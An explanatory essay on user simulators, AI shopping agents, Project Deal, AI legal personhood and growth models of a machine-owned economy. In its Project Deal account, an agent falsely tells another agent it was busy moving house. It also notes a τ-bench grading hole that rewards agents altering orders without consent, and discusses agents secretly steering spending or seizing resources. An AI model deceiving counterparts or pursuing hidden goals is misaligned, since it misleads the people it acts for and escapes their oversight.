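# Would an economy run by and for AI systems still need simulated humans?

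## What are simulated humans used for, and what would it mean for an AI to be the customer?

A simulated human is a computer model that stands in for a person. The simplest kind is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) with a written instruction to play a customer. The most detailed kind would be a full copy of a human mind, which nobody has built. Many of the simulated humans at work today are user simulators, which play the user of an AI system while developers train or test that system. Developers want them because people are the main customers and overseers of what they build. But AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, have started to do some of the searching, haggling and buying that people used to do. If AI systems became the main customers and decision-makers, people might or might not still be worth simulating, and no one seems to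 have written about exactly this question. There is related work in computer science, economics and philosophy, and the most concrete part of it is about testing customer-service bots.

### One episode with a simulated customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) puts an AI agent to work at the service desks of a mock online shop and a mock airline. The shop has a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has a document of shop rules and a set of tools, which are small programs that look up an order or book a return. A second language model, GPT-4 in the original version, plays the customer.

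One of these customers is Yusuf Rossi. Before the conversation starts, the simulator receives a short instruction that the agent never sees. It gives Rossi's name, postcode and order number, and says he wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB lighting is available, he will take one with no backlight. The instruction also describes him as detail-oriented and wanting everything handled in one go. The fallback matters for grading because Yao and colleagues reworked each instruction over repeated trial runs until only one final state of the database could count as correct.

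The simulator opens by giving the order number and mentioning a couple of exchanges. The agent asks for an email address to confirm who is writing. The simulator declines and offers a name and postcode instead, and the agent runs a tool that finds the account. When the agent asks for details, the simulator describes only the keyboard. The agent looks up the order and the stock list, finds that the exact model is unavailable, and offers one keyboard with no backlight at $269.16 and one with a white backlight at $244.91. The simulator picks the first, as the instruction requires, and confirms. The agent then runs the exchange tool for the keyboard alone, which records a $3.17 refund and changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested".

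The simulator brings up the thermostat only now. The agent finds the right one, gets a second confirmation and runs the exchange tool again. The tool returns an error because the shop exchanges items only on orders still marked as delivered, and the agent passes the case to a human. Under the agent's rule document, the exchange tool works once per order, so the agent should have collected every item first.

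A plain program does the marking. The reward for an episode is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database matches the correct one exactly. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact the customer needed. (Another customer, Mei Davis, wants to know the savings from two options, so the agent has to mention both 54.04 and 41.64.) Rossi's database shows one exchange where there should be two, so the reward is 0. In a test, that number goes into the agent's score. In reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system makes many attempts and the high-scoring ones become more likely, a number like it changes the agent. The check has a hole that Yao and colleagues acknowledge: an agent that alters an order without the customer's consent can still earn a 1.

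The simulated customer made this task hard by mentioning the second item late and by not knowing the shop's rule. Yao and colleagues consider that fair, since real customers don't know such rules either. A successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), gave the customer a mock phone, so the agent had to talk the customer through switching off airplane mode. Some of the customers had an "easy" persona, comfortable with the technology, and others had a "hard" one, with little technical knowledge. Barres and colleagues also ran tasks with no customer, in which the agent worked the phone directly. Success rates dropped by around 20% when a customer had to do part of the work. Some of that drop probably comes from having to coordinate with any second party, human or not.

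### Partner, judge and respondent

In Rossi's episode, the simulated human was only a conversation partner. But many tasks have no database to check at the end. If someone asks for help with a personal statement, the only real measure is a person's opinion of the result, and developers often have a language model supply that opinion too. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) points out that this is a separate job from playing the user, and the same model need not do both.

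Some researchers do combine the two. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), simulated customers fill in a survey about the agent's performance after the conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares assistants that learn from the simulated user's own reward with assistants that learn from an outside judge model.

A simulated human can also answer surveys when no AI product is being tested. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) mentions social scientists who simulate particular human subpopulations, and a market researcher could ask the same kind of model about a new product. These uses would probably not all disappear at the same time. A simulated conversation partner is useful while people talk to the system themselves, but a simulated judge or survey respondent stands in for someone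 whose approval or spending can still matter after they stop talking to it directly.

### Why developers simulate people

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) explains that simulators are used because recruiting people for every evaluation is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. Balog and Zhai add that users' time is scarce and that privacy concerns can make real interaction data hard to get.

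Simulated customers are much cheaper than human ones. In 2024, the simulated customer in τ-bench's shop cost $0.23 per task, compared with $0.38 for the agent. Jain and Sandhu (2026) tried seven models as the customer in *UserProxyBench* and paid between $0.006 and $0.18 per conversation. They estimate that simulated customers for a training pass with 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $1,100, using a mid-priced model. At an illustrative $5 per conversation, human customers for the same pass would cost $320,000, and they would have to be available whenever the training run needed them.

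Simulated customers are also useful because they can repeat the same request many times. A human volunteer asked to return the same keyboard eight times would no longer behave much like a customer. To test an agent's reliability, Yao and colleagues measured the chance that it succeeds at the same task on every one of several tries. GPT-4o, the best agent they tested, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its chance of solving a task eight times out of eight was below 25%. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and GPT-5.5 solved 89% of the shop tasks with one of Jain and Sandhu's simulated customers. But results are repeatable only if the simulator stays the same. When Jain and Sandhu changed only the model playing the customer, the same agent's average score ranged from 64% to 80%.

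### Does practice on simulated people carry over to real ones?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a person. Another was the same model trained further on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Each simulator had a hidden goal, much like Rossi's. Two judge models, which could see that goal, scored every conversation. Then 283 people worked on a writing task with two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns, picking the better reply each time.

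People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained original 51% of the time, which is about chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the original 58% of the time, and to the role-play-trained assistant 57% of the time. Role-play training did raise the assistant's score with the role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but it had adapted the assistant to a kind of user that doesn't exist outside the laboratory.

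A 58% win rate is a modest gain, and the human test covered only small assistants and writing tasks. Still, *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a compatible result for agents, which did better across eight environments after practicing with a purpose-built user simulator than after practicing with GPT-5.5 in the user's role. The users in the final test were also simulated, so this result is weaker evidence about people.

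On a benchmark of real user requests, the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator beat the role-play-trained one by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Compared with the untrained original, it became clearer and more specific, but its numerical accuracy and the correctness of its code did not change significantly. Suh and colleagues conclude that the practice improved how the assistant engages with a user and had little effect on its underlying problem-solving. If that holds for larger systems, which the study did not test, simulated people mostly teach an AI system to deal with people, and a system that never deals with people would have little use for that training.

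### Whose money is it?

The word "customer" covers both the party that does the shopping and the party it shops for, two roles that AI can separate. Economists call the second party the principal. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on markets with AI agents, uses the term for any consumer, firm or platform that deploys an agent. Here it is more useful to define the principal slightly more strictly, as the party whose goals an agent acts for and who bears the gain or loss.

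An AI delegate is an AI agent acting for a human or a human-owned firm. For example, an agent buying running shoes for someone may compare shops, negotiate and pay without that person opening a web page, but the person wears the shoes and loses money if they don't fit. An AI principal is an AI system that spends resources or gives instructions for its own goals, not on behalf of any human or human-owned firm. An example would be a system that rents computing power to continue a project nobody assigned to it, using money that no person or company has a claim to. A company's agent that buys server time unsupervised is still a delegate, because the company pays the bill and gets the benefit.

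Shahidi and colleagues envision agents that can send and receive money and use computing resources, which covers much of what an AI principal would need in practice. But all of these agents act for human principals, and the chapter leaves superintelligent AI aside, so it is evidence only about AI delegates.

They also describe the demand for AI agents as derived demand, the economist's term for wanting something because of what it helps you get. Nobody hires an agent for the pleasure of watching it compare prices for gas grills. The same reasoning extends to simulated humans, although this step isn't in their chapter. A developer pays for a simulated Rossi because a shop wants a competent service agent, and the shop wants one because it expects customers like Rossi. (Companion chatbots are a partial exception, since their users want the simulated company itself. Those users are human, so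 the demand still starts with a person.)

If the demand for simulated humans is derived, it can fall in two ways, and the second would reduce it much more than the first. First, Rossi might send an AI delegate to arrange the exchange. The shop's agent would then be talking to software, so the shop would have less reason to practise on simulated shoppers. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the models that AI agents train and plan with, treats the human user as one part of an agent's surroundings, alongside websites and software. In principle, another AI could take the user's place there. Rossi would still decide whether the new keyboard was the right one, though, so a model of his preferences might keep its value. Second, the customer might be an AI principal. Rossi would then have no part in the transaction, and there would be no commercial reason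 to simulate him unless he mattered to someone else.

### Why philosophers care

Whether anyone would want simulated humans also matters to the simulation argument. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three propositions is true: almost no civilizations at our level survive to reach technological maturity; almost no mature civilizations run many ancestor simulations, which simulate minds like those in their own past; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Let $f_P$ be the fraction of civilizations that reach maturity, $f_I$ the fraction of those that are interested in running such simulations, and $N_I$ the average number that an interested civilization runs. The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who are simulated is then $f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)$. If only 1% of civilizations mature and only 1% of those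 are interested, but each interested one runs a million simulations, about 99% of these people are simulated. The result therefore depends heavily on whether $f_I$ is close to zero, and commercial use is one possible motive that would keep it above zero. Bostrom counts a civilization as interested even if only some of its members have the desire and resources to run simulations, so a few firms with a use for simulated people could be enough.

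The chatbot that plays Rossi would not count towards that total, at least on Bostrom's assumptions. His argument requires simulated people who have experiences. He assumes that a computer would produce experiences if it replicated a human brain's processes in fine enough detail, for instance at the level of individual synapses, but he does not assume that human-like behaviour would be enough. The estimates he cites for running one brain range from $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second, whereas a user simulator works from a short written instruction and the conversation so far. Lin and Tomlin call the result "shallow acting". A simulated shopper told to find the best espresso machine, for example, accepts any reasonable suggestion because nothing is at stake for it. Bostrom (2025) allows in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that simulators might render minor characters with techniques that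 need less computation and produce no conscious experience. A firm testing its returns desk would presumably do the same, since a simulated customer costing less than a cent can already do the job. Commercial demand for simulated humans could therefore be enormous without adding any minds of the kind that Bostrom's argument counts.

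## How far have AI agents already taken the place of human users and customers?

Bots probably request more web pages than people do now. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, traced 57.5% of page requests in June 2026 to bots, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*. Cloudflare's chief executive had predicted in March that bots wouldn't pass half until the end of 2027. Thales, a French security company, puts their share at 53% and says they passed half in 2023. The estimates differ partly because nobody can observe the whole web. Cloudflare's network covers a little over 20% of it, according to the company's own report, *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear).

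But a bot is any program that requests pages automatically, and many bots aren't standing in for a customer. Some are crawlers that copy a shop's catalogue to train a language model, for example. Weiss and colleagues sorted crawlers by purpose and found that AI training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025.

AI agents that click links and fill in forms are a much smaller group. Traffic from them grew by 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold, according to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). The figures cover only the traffic that HUMAN Security, a cybersecurity firm, handles for its roughly 1,200 customers. Even after that growth, agents made up just 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the report, up from what must have been well under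 a tenth of a percent at the start of the year. Nearly all the rest came from training crawlers and from scrapers, which collect data such as prices for immediate use.

Request counts are also a poor guide to how much human activity agents have replaced. Sandi Besen, a research engineer at IBM, notes that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. If a person loaded one page per errand and an agent loaded 20, agents could make 57.5% of all requests while running only about 6% of the errands. People usually load more than one page, so the real gap would be smaller. Request counts can also understate agents' activity, because detection systems miss agents that pass for people by driving an ordinary browser.

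Most visits by AI agents look like research. In July 2026, 76% of the agent activity that HUMAN Security observed was on product and search pages, and 2.6% was on checkout and payment pages. HUMAN Security's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* reports a checkout share of 2.3% for 2025. The low checkout share doesn't prove that agents rarely buy, because any careful shopper looks at many pages and pays once. Order counts are a better measure of purchases.

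### How much do agents buy?

Reports on AI shopping often mix up two kinds of sale. In one, a chatbot recommends a product and a person clicks through to the shop and buys it. In the other, an AI agent places the order itself.

Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to American retail sites from AI services rose by 91% from the previous Cyber Monday and were 72% more likely to end in a purchase than other visits. But Adobe counts a visit as AI traffic when a consumer clicks on a link, so these visitors were still human. A shop that wants to sell to them still has good reason to test its website on simulated people.

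Forter, a company that screens online payments for fraud, reports in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that AI agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network between November 26 and 30, 2026 as in the previous year's peak season. Agents' orders averaged $218 this season, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Over half of the agents' orders in the week before Cyber Monday came from Muse, an AI agent that Meta had introduced only in September.

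Other evidence suggests that the total is still small despite the 197-fold rise. EMARKETER's *Retailers hold AI commerce advantage over ChatGPT* forecasts $19.74 billion in sales through AI platforms for all of 2026, about 4% less than the firm projected in December 2025. By comparison, American consumers spent $48.6 billion online in the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, according to Adobe. In August, DoorDash's chief executive said that order volume from agents was low across all the delivery company's AI partners, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Bringing Retailers Their Best Customers but Not Closing the Sale*.

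That remark may already be out of date, because DoorDash's chief executive made it before Muse existed. Angelo (2026) reports in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* that Cheq, which verifies shopping agents, recorded a 100-fold surge in agent traffic over 45 days after the release of Muse and a rival called Instinct. Forter, Cheq and HUMAN Security all sell services to businesses worried about agents, so they have a commercial interest in reporting dramatic growth. But they have different customers and all found very fast growth, so I see little reason to doubt that agent traffic is rising.

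Retailers often can't tell how much agents buy from them. In a survey of merchants that Visa Acceptance Solutions commissioned, only 23% could clearly identify both AI-driven visits and the purchases that followed, according to PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail's Next Agentic Commerce Advantage*. Another 21% could recognise the agents' visits but couldn't connect them to sales.

Retailers have trouble identifying which sales involve AI agents, partly because agents mostly use the same pages as people. In the week of Black Friday, 80% of the agent orders on Forter's network went through the store's own website, where the agent filled the cart and typed in the payment details as a shopper would. The other 20% went through checkout systems made for agents. The research and the purchase can also happen in different places. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect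 Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that more than half of the consumers who use AI for research they once did on Amazon still complete the purchase there. A small shop could therefore get a visit from an agent and no sale, while Amazon gets a sale with no sign that an agent was involved.

The user also keeps some control over the order. Meta says that Muse buys only with the user's explicit authorisation, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *Meta 旗下 AI 助理 Muse 橫掃電商訂單 囊括逾半自動下單市占*. The agent has taken over the searching and form-filling, but the user can still look at the price and refuse.

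### A market with agents on both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) removed that last approval. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each person then got a Claude agent with instructions drawn from the interview. The agents posted listings on Slack, an office messaging service, and made offers, haggled and closed deals in ordinary English. Nobody could step in once trading started, and the agents never asked for approval.

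The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and handed over the goods. They rated individual deals at around 4 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that neither side had the advantage, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

The employees didn't know that Anthropic was also comparing two models. It ran the same market four times in parallel, and employees exchanged goods based on only one of the runs. In that run and one other, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most capable models of the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead.

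People with the stronger model, Opus, did better than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps are large for a market where the median price was $12. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. The same two people traded a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

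The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Fairness ratings averaged 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. Twenty-eight participants had Haiku in one of the mixed runs and Opus in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 put the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't make up for a weaker model, as it had no statistically significant effect on what the agent sold or what it paid.

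All the participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading small items with colleagues, so the price gap may be larger or smaller in other markets. It is more worrying that the participants didn't notice the gap, which was about 20% of the typical price. Once an agent does all the bargaining, the main check on its work is the customer's own opinion of the result.

The agents also had little information about the people they represented. One bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, which suited his taste but was probably a bad purchase. In a conversation between agents only, another was arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, and it explained a late reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human on the internet.

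### Has an AI bought anything for itself?

In one Project Deal purchase, an AI agent came close to acting as a principal, buying for itself rather than for a person. Mikaela, an employee, told her agent that it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself. It chose 19 ping-pong balls, offered $3, and told the seller's agent that they were just the sort of weird thing it would want. Anthropic now keeps the balls in its office on Claude's behalf.

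The agent made the choice, and the purchase served no need of Mikaela's. But she gave the agent permission and set the limit, and Anthropic adjusted each person's payout for what their agent had bought, so the money came from her. If she had changed her mind before the trading began, the agent would have had nothing to spend. It's also unclear whether Claude wanted the balls in any sense or just wrote what a character choosing a gift would write.

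On the website RentAHuman, agents hire people to do things that software can't. An agent searches profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task, and pays when the person has done it. The tasks have included checking that a shop address exists and finding a thirsty-looking tree to water. More than 776,000 people have signed up by the platform's count, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by a lawyer who joined the site to see how it works.

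People who sign up on RentAHuman are only offering to work, though. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the site had more than 11,000 job ads, but an ad doesn't show that anyone did the job. The number of people agents have paid doesn't seem to be public, so RentAHuman is better evidence that people are willing to work for agents than that many do.

The agents on the site usually act for the company or developer that connected them to it, according to the commentary in JURIST. In one of Semafor's examples, an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. It may have done this without a specific order, but it was still acting for the convention. The site takes payment through ordinary cards and bank transfers, and an agent can't normally open a bank account, so each payment almost certainly comes from a person's or company's account.

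### Can an AI own property or make a contract?

No legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so when an agent on RentAHuman posts a task and someone accepts it, the worker's contract has to be with someone else. A lawyer writing in JURIST suggests the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the platform. Existing law doesn't clearly settle which of them a worker could sue for unpaid wages.

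*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses two ways to fill this gap, starting from how the law treats companies. A company has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, and people are more willing to sign contracts with it because a court can enforce those contracts against it. AI agents have no comparable system of identity and registration.

The law could require every agent that makes a contract to be registered to a human or an organisation that answers for everything it does. If an owner told an agent to "go make $1 million", and the agent rented a warehouse and never paid, the landlord would then know whom to sue. But courts rarely hold people liable for things they could neither foresee nor prevent. The ordinary law of agency also limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority, and it is hard to say whether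 such a vague instruction authorised renting a warehouse. Hadfield and Koh therefore expect AI agents to need new liability rules.

The other option is to give the agent legal personhood, as corporations have, so that the landlord could sue it directly. This would help only if the agent had assets in its own name that a court could seize. The landlord might then recover the rent even if no human was at fault. But the owner could keep the agent's account almost empty, leaving the landlord with a worthless claim. People can do much the same with a shell company. Lawmakers could respond by requiring a minimum balance or insurance.

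A broader objection is that legal personhood could blur the responsibility of the people behind an agent. A court could still hold the agent and its owner responsible together, but personhood would let the owner, who chose to deploy the agent and could have supervised it, blame the agent. The registration rule seems to me a better fit for agents that work for people, which are the only kind in commercial use today.

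Legal personhood would make an AI principal easier to create, because it would let an AI system hold money that no human could claim. But it wouldn't be enough by itself, because a subsidiary owns property in its own name and still works for its parent company, and an AI agent with a bank account could likewise work for its developer.

AI systems might not need legal personhood to become principals. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that gradually replaces its workers with machines, lets computers make its decisions and finally buys back all its own shares, so that nobody owns it. According to JURIST, he argued that nothing in corporate law would prevent this and that outsiders would hardly notice the change. Such a company would already be a legal person, so it could own property and sign contracts without any new law about AI. The company is a thought experiment,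 however, and a court or legislature that met a real one might well object.

### Delegates, so far

The available evidence suggests that people have so far delegated tasks to AI agents while remaining the customers. Muse orders things for its users, the agents in Project Deal traded with their owners' budgets, and the agents on RentAHuman usually have a company or developer behind them. Even the money for the ping-pong balls came out of an employee's payout. People like Yusuf Rossi, the simulated customer with the keyboard to exchange, have begun to use software to shop for them, but they still supply the money and have to live with what it buys.

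These records show whose account paid for an order, but not whose goals the agent was pursuing when it placed the order. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers train AI agents to optimise for something, but nobody can be sure what it is. In Forter's data, an agent that steered its user's spending towards its own goals would look like any other agent ordering on a user's behalf. The user might not notice either, since the employees in Project Deal couldn't tell a weaker negotiator from a stronger one.

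## Could an economy keep running with few or no human customers?

An obvious objection to an economy run by AI systems is that if machines did all the work, people would earn nothing and nobody would buy what the machines made. The present economy depends on people as both workers and buyers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts American consumer spending at around 70% of GDP and payments for labour at around 60%.

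Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, illustrates the objection with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. The owners supply the nets and ladders, and each want no more than 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers all move to the coconut groves and may even be better off, because fish is now cheap. When machines take over the coconut picking too, no jobs are left for the workers. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines sit idle.

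Imas also works through the objection with numbers. Suppose people spend a fixed amount $B$ whatever they earn, plus a fraction $m$ of their income. If firms produce only what people buy, output is

$$Y = \frac{B}{1 - m}$$

In a hypothetical economy, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. When workers receive 60% of all income, the overall share of each extra dollar that is spent, $m$, is 0.62. If spending that doesn't depend on current income, $B$, is 38, output is 100. Then AI cuts workers' share of income to 5%, and $m$ drops to 0.235. Lower prices raise $B$ only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

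This version leaves out investment, so the owners' savings do nothing. In a second version owners can invest their savings, but output falls to about 37. Keeping it at 100 would require them to invest more than half of everything produced, up from 15%, which Imas considers unrealistic unless many more profitable investments turn up. He still doubts that AI would shrink a real economy, because the workers' share would have to fall extremely far, rich people tend to find new things to want, and governments would probably step in first. All three reasons rely on human buyers, but the owners' savings could also go into machines whose only customers are other machines.

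### Machines that buy from machines

The mathematician John von Neumann described an economy that could keep running with few or no human customers in a 1937 paper, reprinted as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1971). Its goods are made mainly from one another, and production can be circular. In a made-up economy with two products, for example, making one unit of compute (computing power) uses 0.2 units of compute and 0.3 of energy, and making one unit of energy uses 0.4 units of compute and 0.1 of energy.

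Start with a stock of 4 compute and 3 energy. That is exactly enough to make 8 compute, which takes 1.6 compute and 2.4 energy, and 6 energy, which takes the remaining 2.4 compute and 0.6 energy. Output is double the original stock. The producers then buy all of it from each other for the next round:

| | Compute | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | 8 | 6 |
| Compute producers buy | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Energy producers buy | 4.8 | 1.2 |
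| Left over | 0 | 0 |

With these purchases they make 16 compute and 12 energy, and the economy doubles again. At a price of $1 for a unit of either product, the producers' income covers their spending, which is $8 for compute producers and $6 for energy producers. Each unit costs 50 cents to make, so every producer earns a 100% profit and reinvests it, without any person buying anything.

Human customers would slow this economy down. If people consumed a quarter of each round's output, 6 compute and 4.5 energy would remain, and the next round would yield 12 and 9. Growth would fall from 100% to 50%. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* gives the general rule that growth equals the rate of profit times the fraction of profits that their owners save. Here people consume half the profits, so growth is half the profit rate. In *Economic Expansion and the Interest Rate in Generalized von Neumann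 Models*, Morishima (1960) let consumption respond to prices, interest and wages, and still found solutions in which the whole economy grows at a steady rate.

So, arithmetically, an economy can run without human buyers. The two-product economy leaves out a lot, including limits on land and ore, which would eventually stop a real economy from doubling. But a real economy could keep running without growing, by producing just enough to replace what wears out. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) includes a fixed factor such as land or energy in its model and still finds that an economy of machines alone is feasible.

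### Why would anyone run such an economy?

*Ascended Economy*, a speculative essay, describes a company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other forever and fill the universe with steel and robots that nobody wanted. The essay also gives a good reason to doubt this would happen. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones to companies that sold to people, and so on. Nobody would pay to set up a pointless loop, so one would have to form by accident. Humans also own the shares at the end of the chain, however many companies own other companies.

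But human owners might want more machines without wanting more goods. Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), points out that rich people already compete over the size of their fortunes, and that competition between just two people could in principle direct nearly all income to capital (machines, buildings and other productive property). Military spending can work the same way, since a country at war wants more weapons than its enemy, however many the enemy has. An economy like this would have few human customers, but humans would still own all of it.

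The buyers could also be AI principals, which spend to pursue their own goals. Standard economic categories don't fit them well. Economists count what people buy for themselves as consumption and what firms spend on machines as investment, which makes sense as long as the machines exist to serve people. Korinek proposes treating people and machines alike, as entities that absorb spending to maintain themselves, improve or multiply, and he notes that a machine doesn't need consciousness to do this.

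It follows that some AI spending should count as consumption. When a shop's AI delegate rents a server to answer customers, the rent is a cost of serving them. When an AI principal rents the same server for a project that it pursues for its own sake, the rent is consumption, like a person's spending on a holiday, because it doesn't go toward serving anyone else. This also changes the answer to the island puzzle, because an AI principal that owned some of the machines and had a use for the other 9,800 fish and coconuts would end the slump without feeding any workers.

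This spending can count as consumption even if it benefits no one. Economists usually judge markets by a theorem which says that, under certain conditions, competition leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes those who make the choices are also those whose welfare counts. If AI systems make choices too, someone has to decide whether their welfare counts before calling the result efficient. A market could fully meet the goals of AI principals and still be worthless by any human standard.

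*AI Agent Economics* (2026) offers some evidence that AI agents can trade without a human telling them to. In its experiments, agents needed energy to keep operating and could get more resources through productive work. They had no economic instructions, but they produced things, exchanged resources and gave each other temporary support. However, scarcity was part of the experimental design, so the results don't show whether agents elsewhere will ever have to work to keep operating.

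AI principals would also need to own something, which current law makes difficult. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) lists several ways around this. Managers might give AI systems control of a company's earnings because competitors were doing the same, lawmakers might grant them legal personhood, or a system might use human front men or take what it wanted. Kulveit and colleagues consider competitive pressure the main danger, since a firm that insisted on human oversight of every decision would be slower than its rivals.

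An economy with human owners but few human workers therefore seems much more likely than one with AI owners. It needs only very capable machines and rich people who reinvest most of what they earn. An AI-owned economy needs those machines and either a change in the law or a loss of human control. *Ascended Economy* ends by predicting that its own scenario won't happen, because superintelligent AI would upset everything before such an economy could form.

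### How fast would humans lose ground?

If AI principals come to own property, humans' share of all wealth could shrink towards zero even if everyone respects everyone else's property. Growiec and colleagues expect this in what they call a dual economy, where humans and AI systems each accumulate machines and the AI side grows faster.

The speed depends on how much people consume. Say human wealth earns a return $r$ each year and people use up a fraction $c$ of it, so it grows at $r - c$. If the world's total wealth grows at $g$, the human share $s$ changes at the rate

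$$\frac{1}{s}\frac{ds}{dt} = r - c - g$$

When the return on wealth ($r$) equals the growth rate ($g$), people's share of wealth shrinks at the rate at which they consume their wealth. At 3% a year, the share halves in about 23 years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.03), and 5% of the original share is left after a century. This happens even without theft, because people spend part of their returns on living and the other owners don't.

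But the rule for von Neumann's economy implies that the return equals the growth rate only if owners as a whole reinvest practically everything. While humans own most of the wealth and consume some of it, their consumption keeps the whole economy's growth below the return. If AI principals reinvest everything and humans don't, the human share of wealth, $s$, shrinks at a rate of $c(1 - s)$, where $c$ is the fraction of their wealth that humans consume each year. The decline is therefore slow while $s is large. If humans started with 90% of all wealth and consumed 3% of theirs each year, their share would take about 73 years to fall to 50% and another 37 to fall to 25%. After that, the halving time would approach 23 years.

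*Ascended Economy* describes a philanthropist who sets up an independent AI charity to fund mathematics, and argues that the charity would matter little because it would hold perhaps 0.1% of the money. That is true at first, but if the charity reinvested everything instead of funding mathematics, it would own half the world's wealth after about 230 years. If AI systems owned nothing, however, the human share would stay at 100% no matter how much people consumed.

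The calculation assumes that both sides earn the same return, that humans live entirely off their wealth, and that AI principals consume nothing. The human share would hold if any of these assumptions were wrong by enough in humans' favour. Humans seem unlikely to earn the higher return, since AI systems might well be the better investors. It is less clear that AI principals would consume nothing. If they spent 3% of their wealth each year on their own projects, their wealth would grow no faster than humans' and the human share would stay the same. A few that spent less could still outgrow all the rest, just as the mathematics charity could outgrow the human race. People could also save more, but to keep their share against owners who never spend, they would have to stop consuming their wealth altogether. They would then need income from wages or redistribution.

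### Does a smaller share leave people poorer?

People can grow richer even as their share of total wealth falls. If wealth earns 10% a year and people consume 3% of theirs, human wealth grows at 7%. Their share halves in 23 years, but over that time total wealth grows tenfold and human wealth fivefold.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people keep or even gain purchasing power but lose influence over what the economy does. Almost all economic activity might eventually go into vast computing projects with no human purpose. They consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's living standards fall, because humanity could no longer direct most of its resources. For anyone selling to people, however, total human spending matters at least as much as its share of the economy, and the total could keep rising for a long time.

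In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or supply chains that people depend on could decay because other customers paid better. In the example above, if the price of farmland rose tenfold along with total wealth, people with five times as much money could buy only half as much land. Meanwhile, computing and entertainment might be almost free.

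*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) uses this point against Bostrom's more hopeful argument that even a minute fraction of an astronomically large economy would make everyone rich. If growth took place mostly in the virtual world while food stayed scarce, a minute fraction of income would buy a minute fraction of the food. The article mentions the role in recent famines of biofuels, which divert crops from food. Korinek also identifies scarce things that nobody can make more of as the main danger to people in a shared economy.

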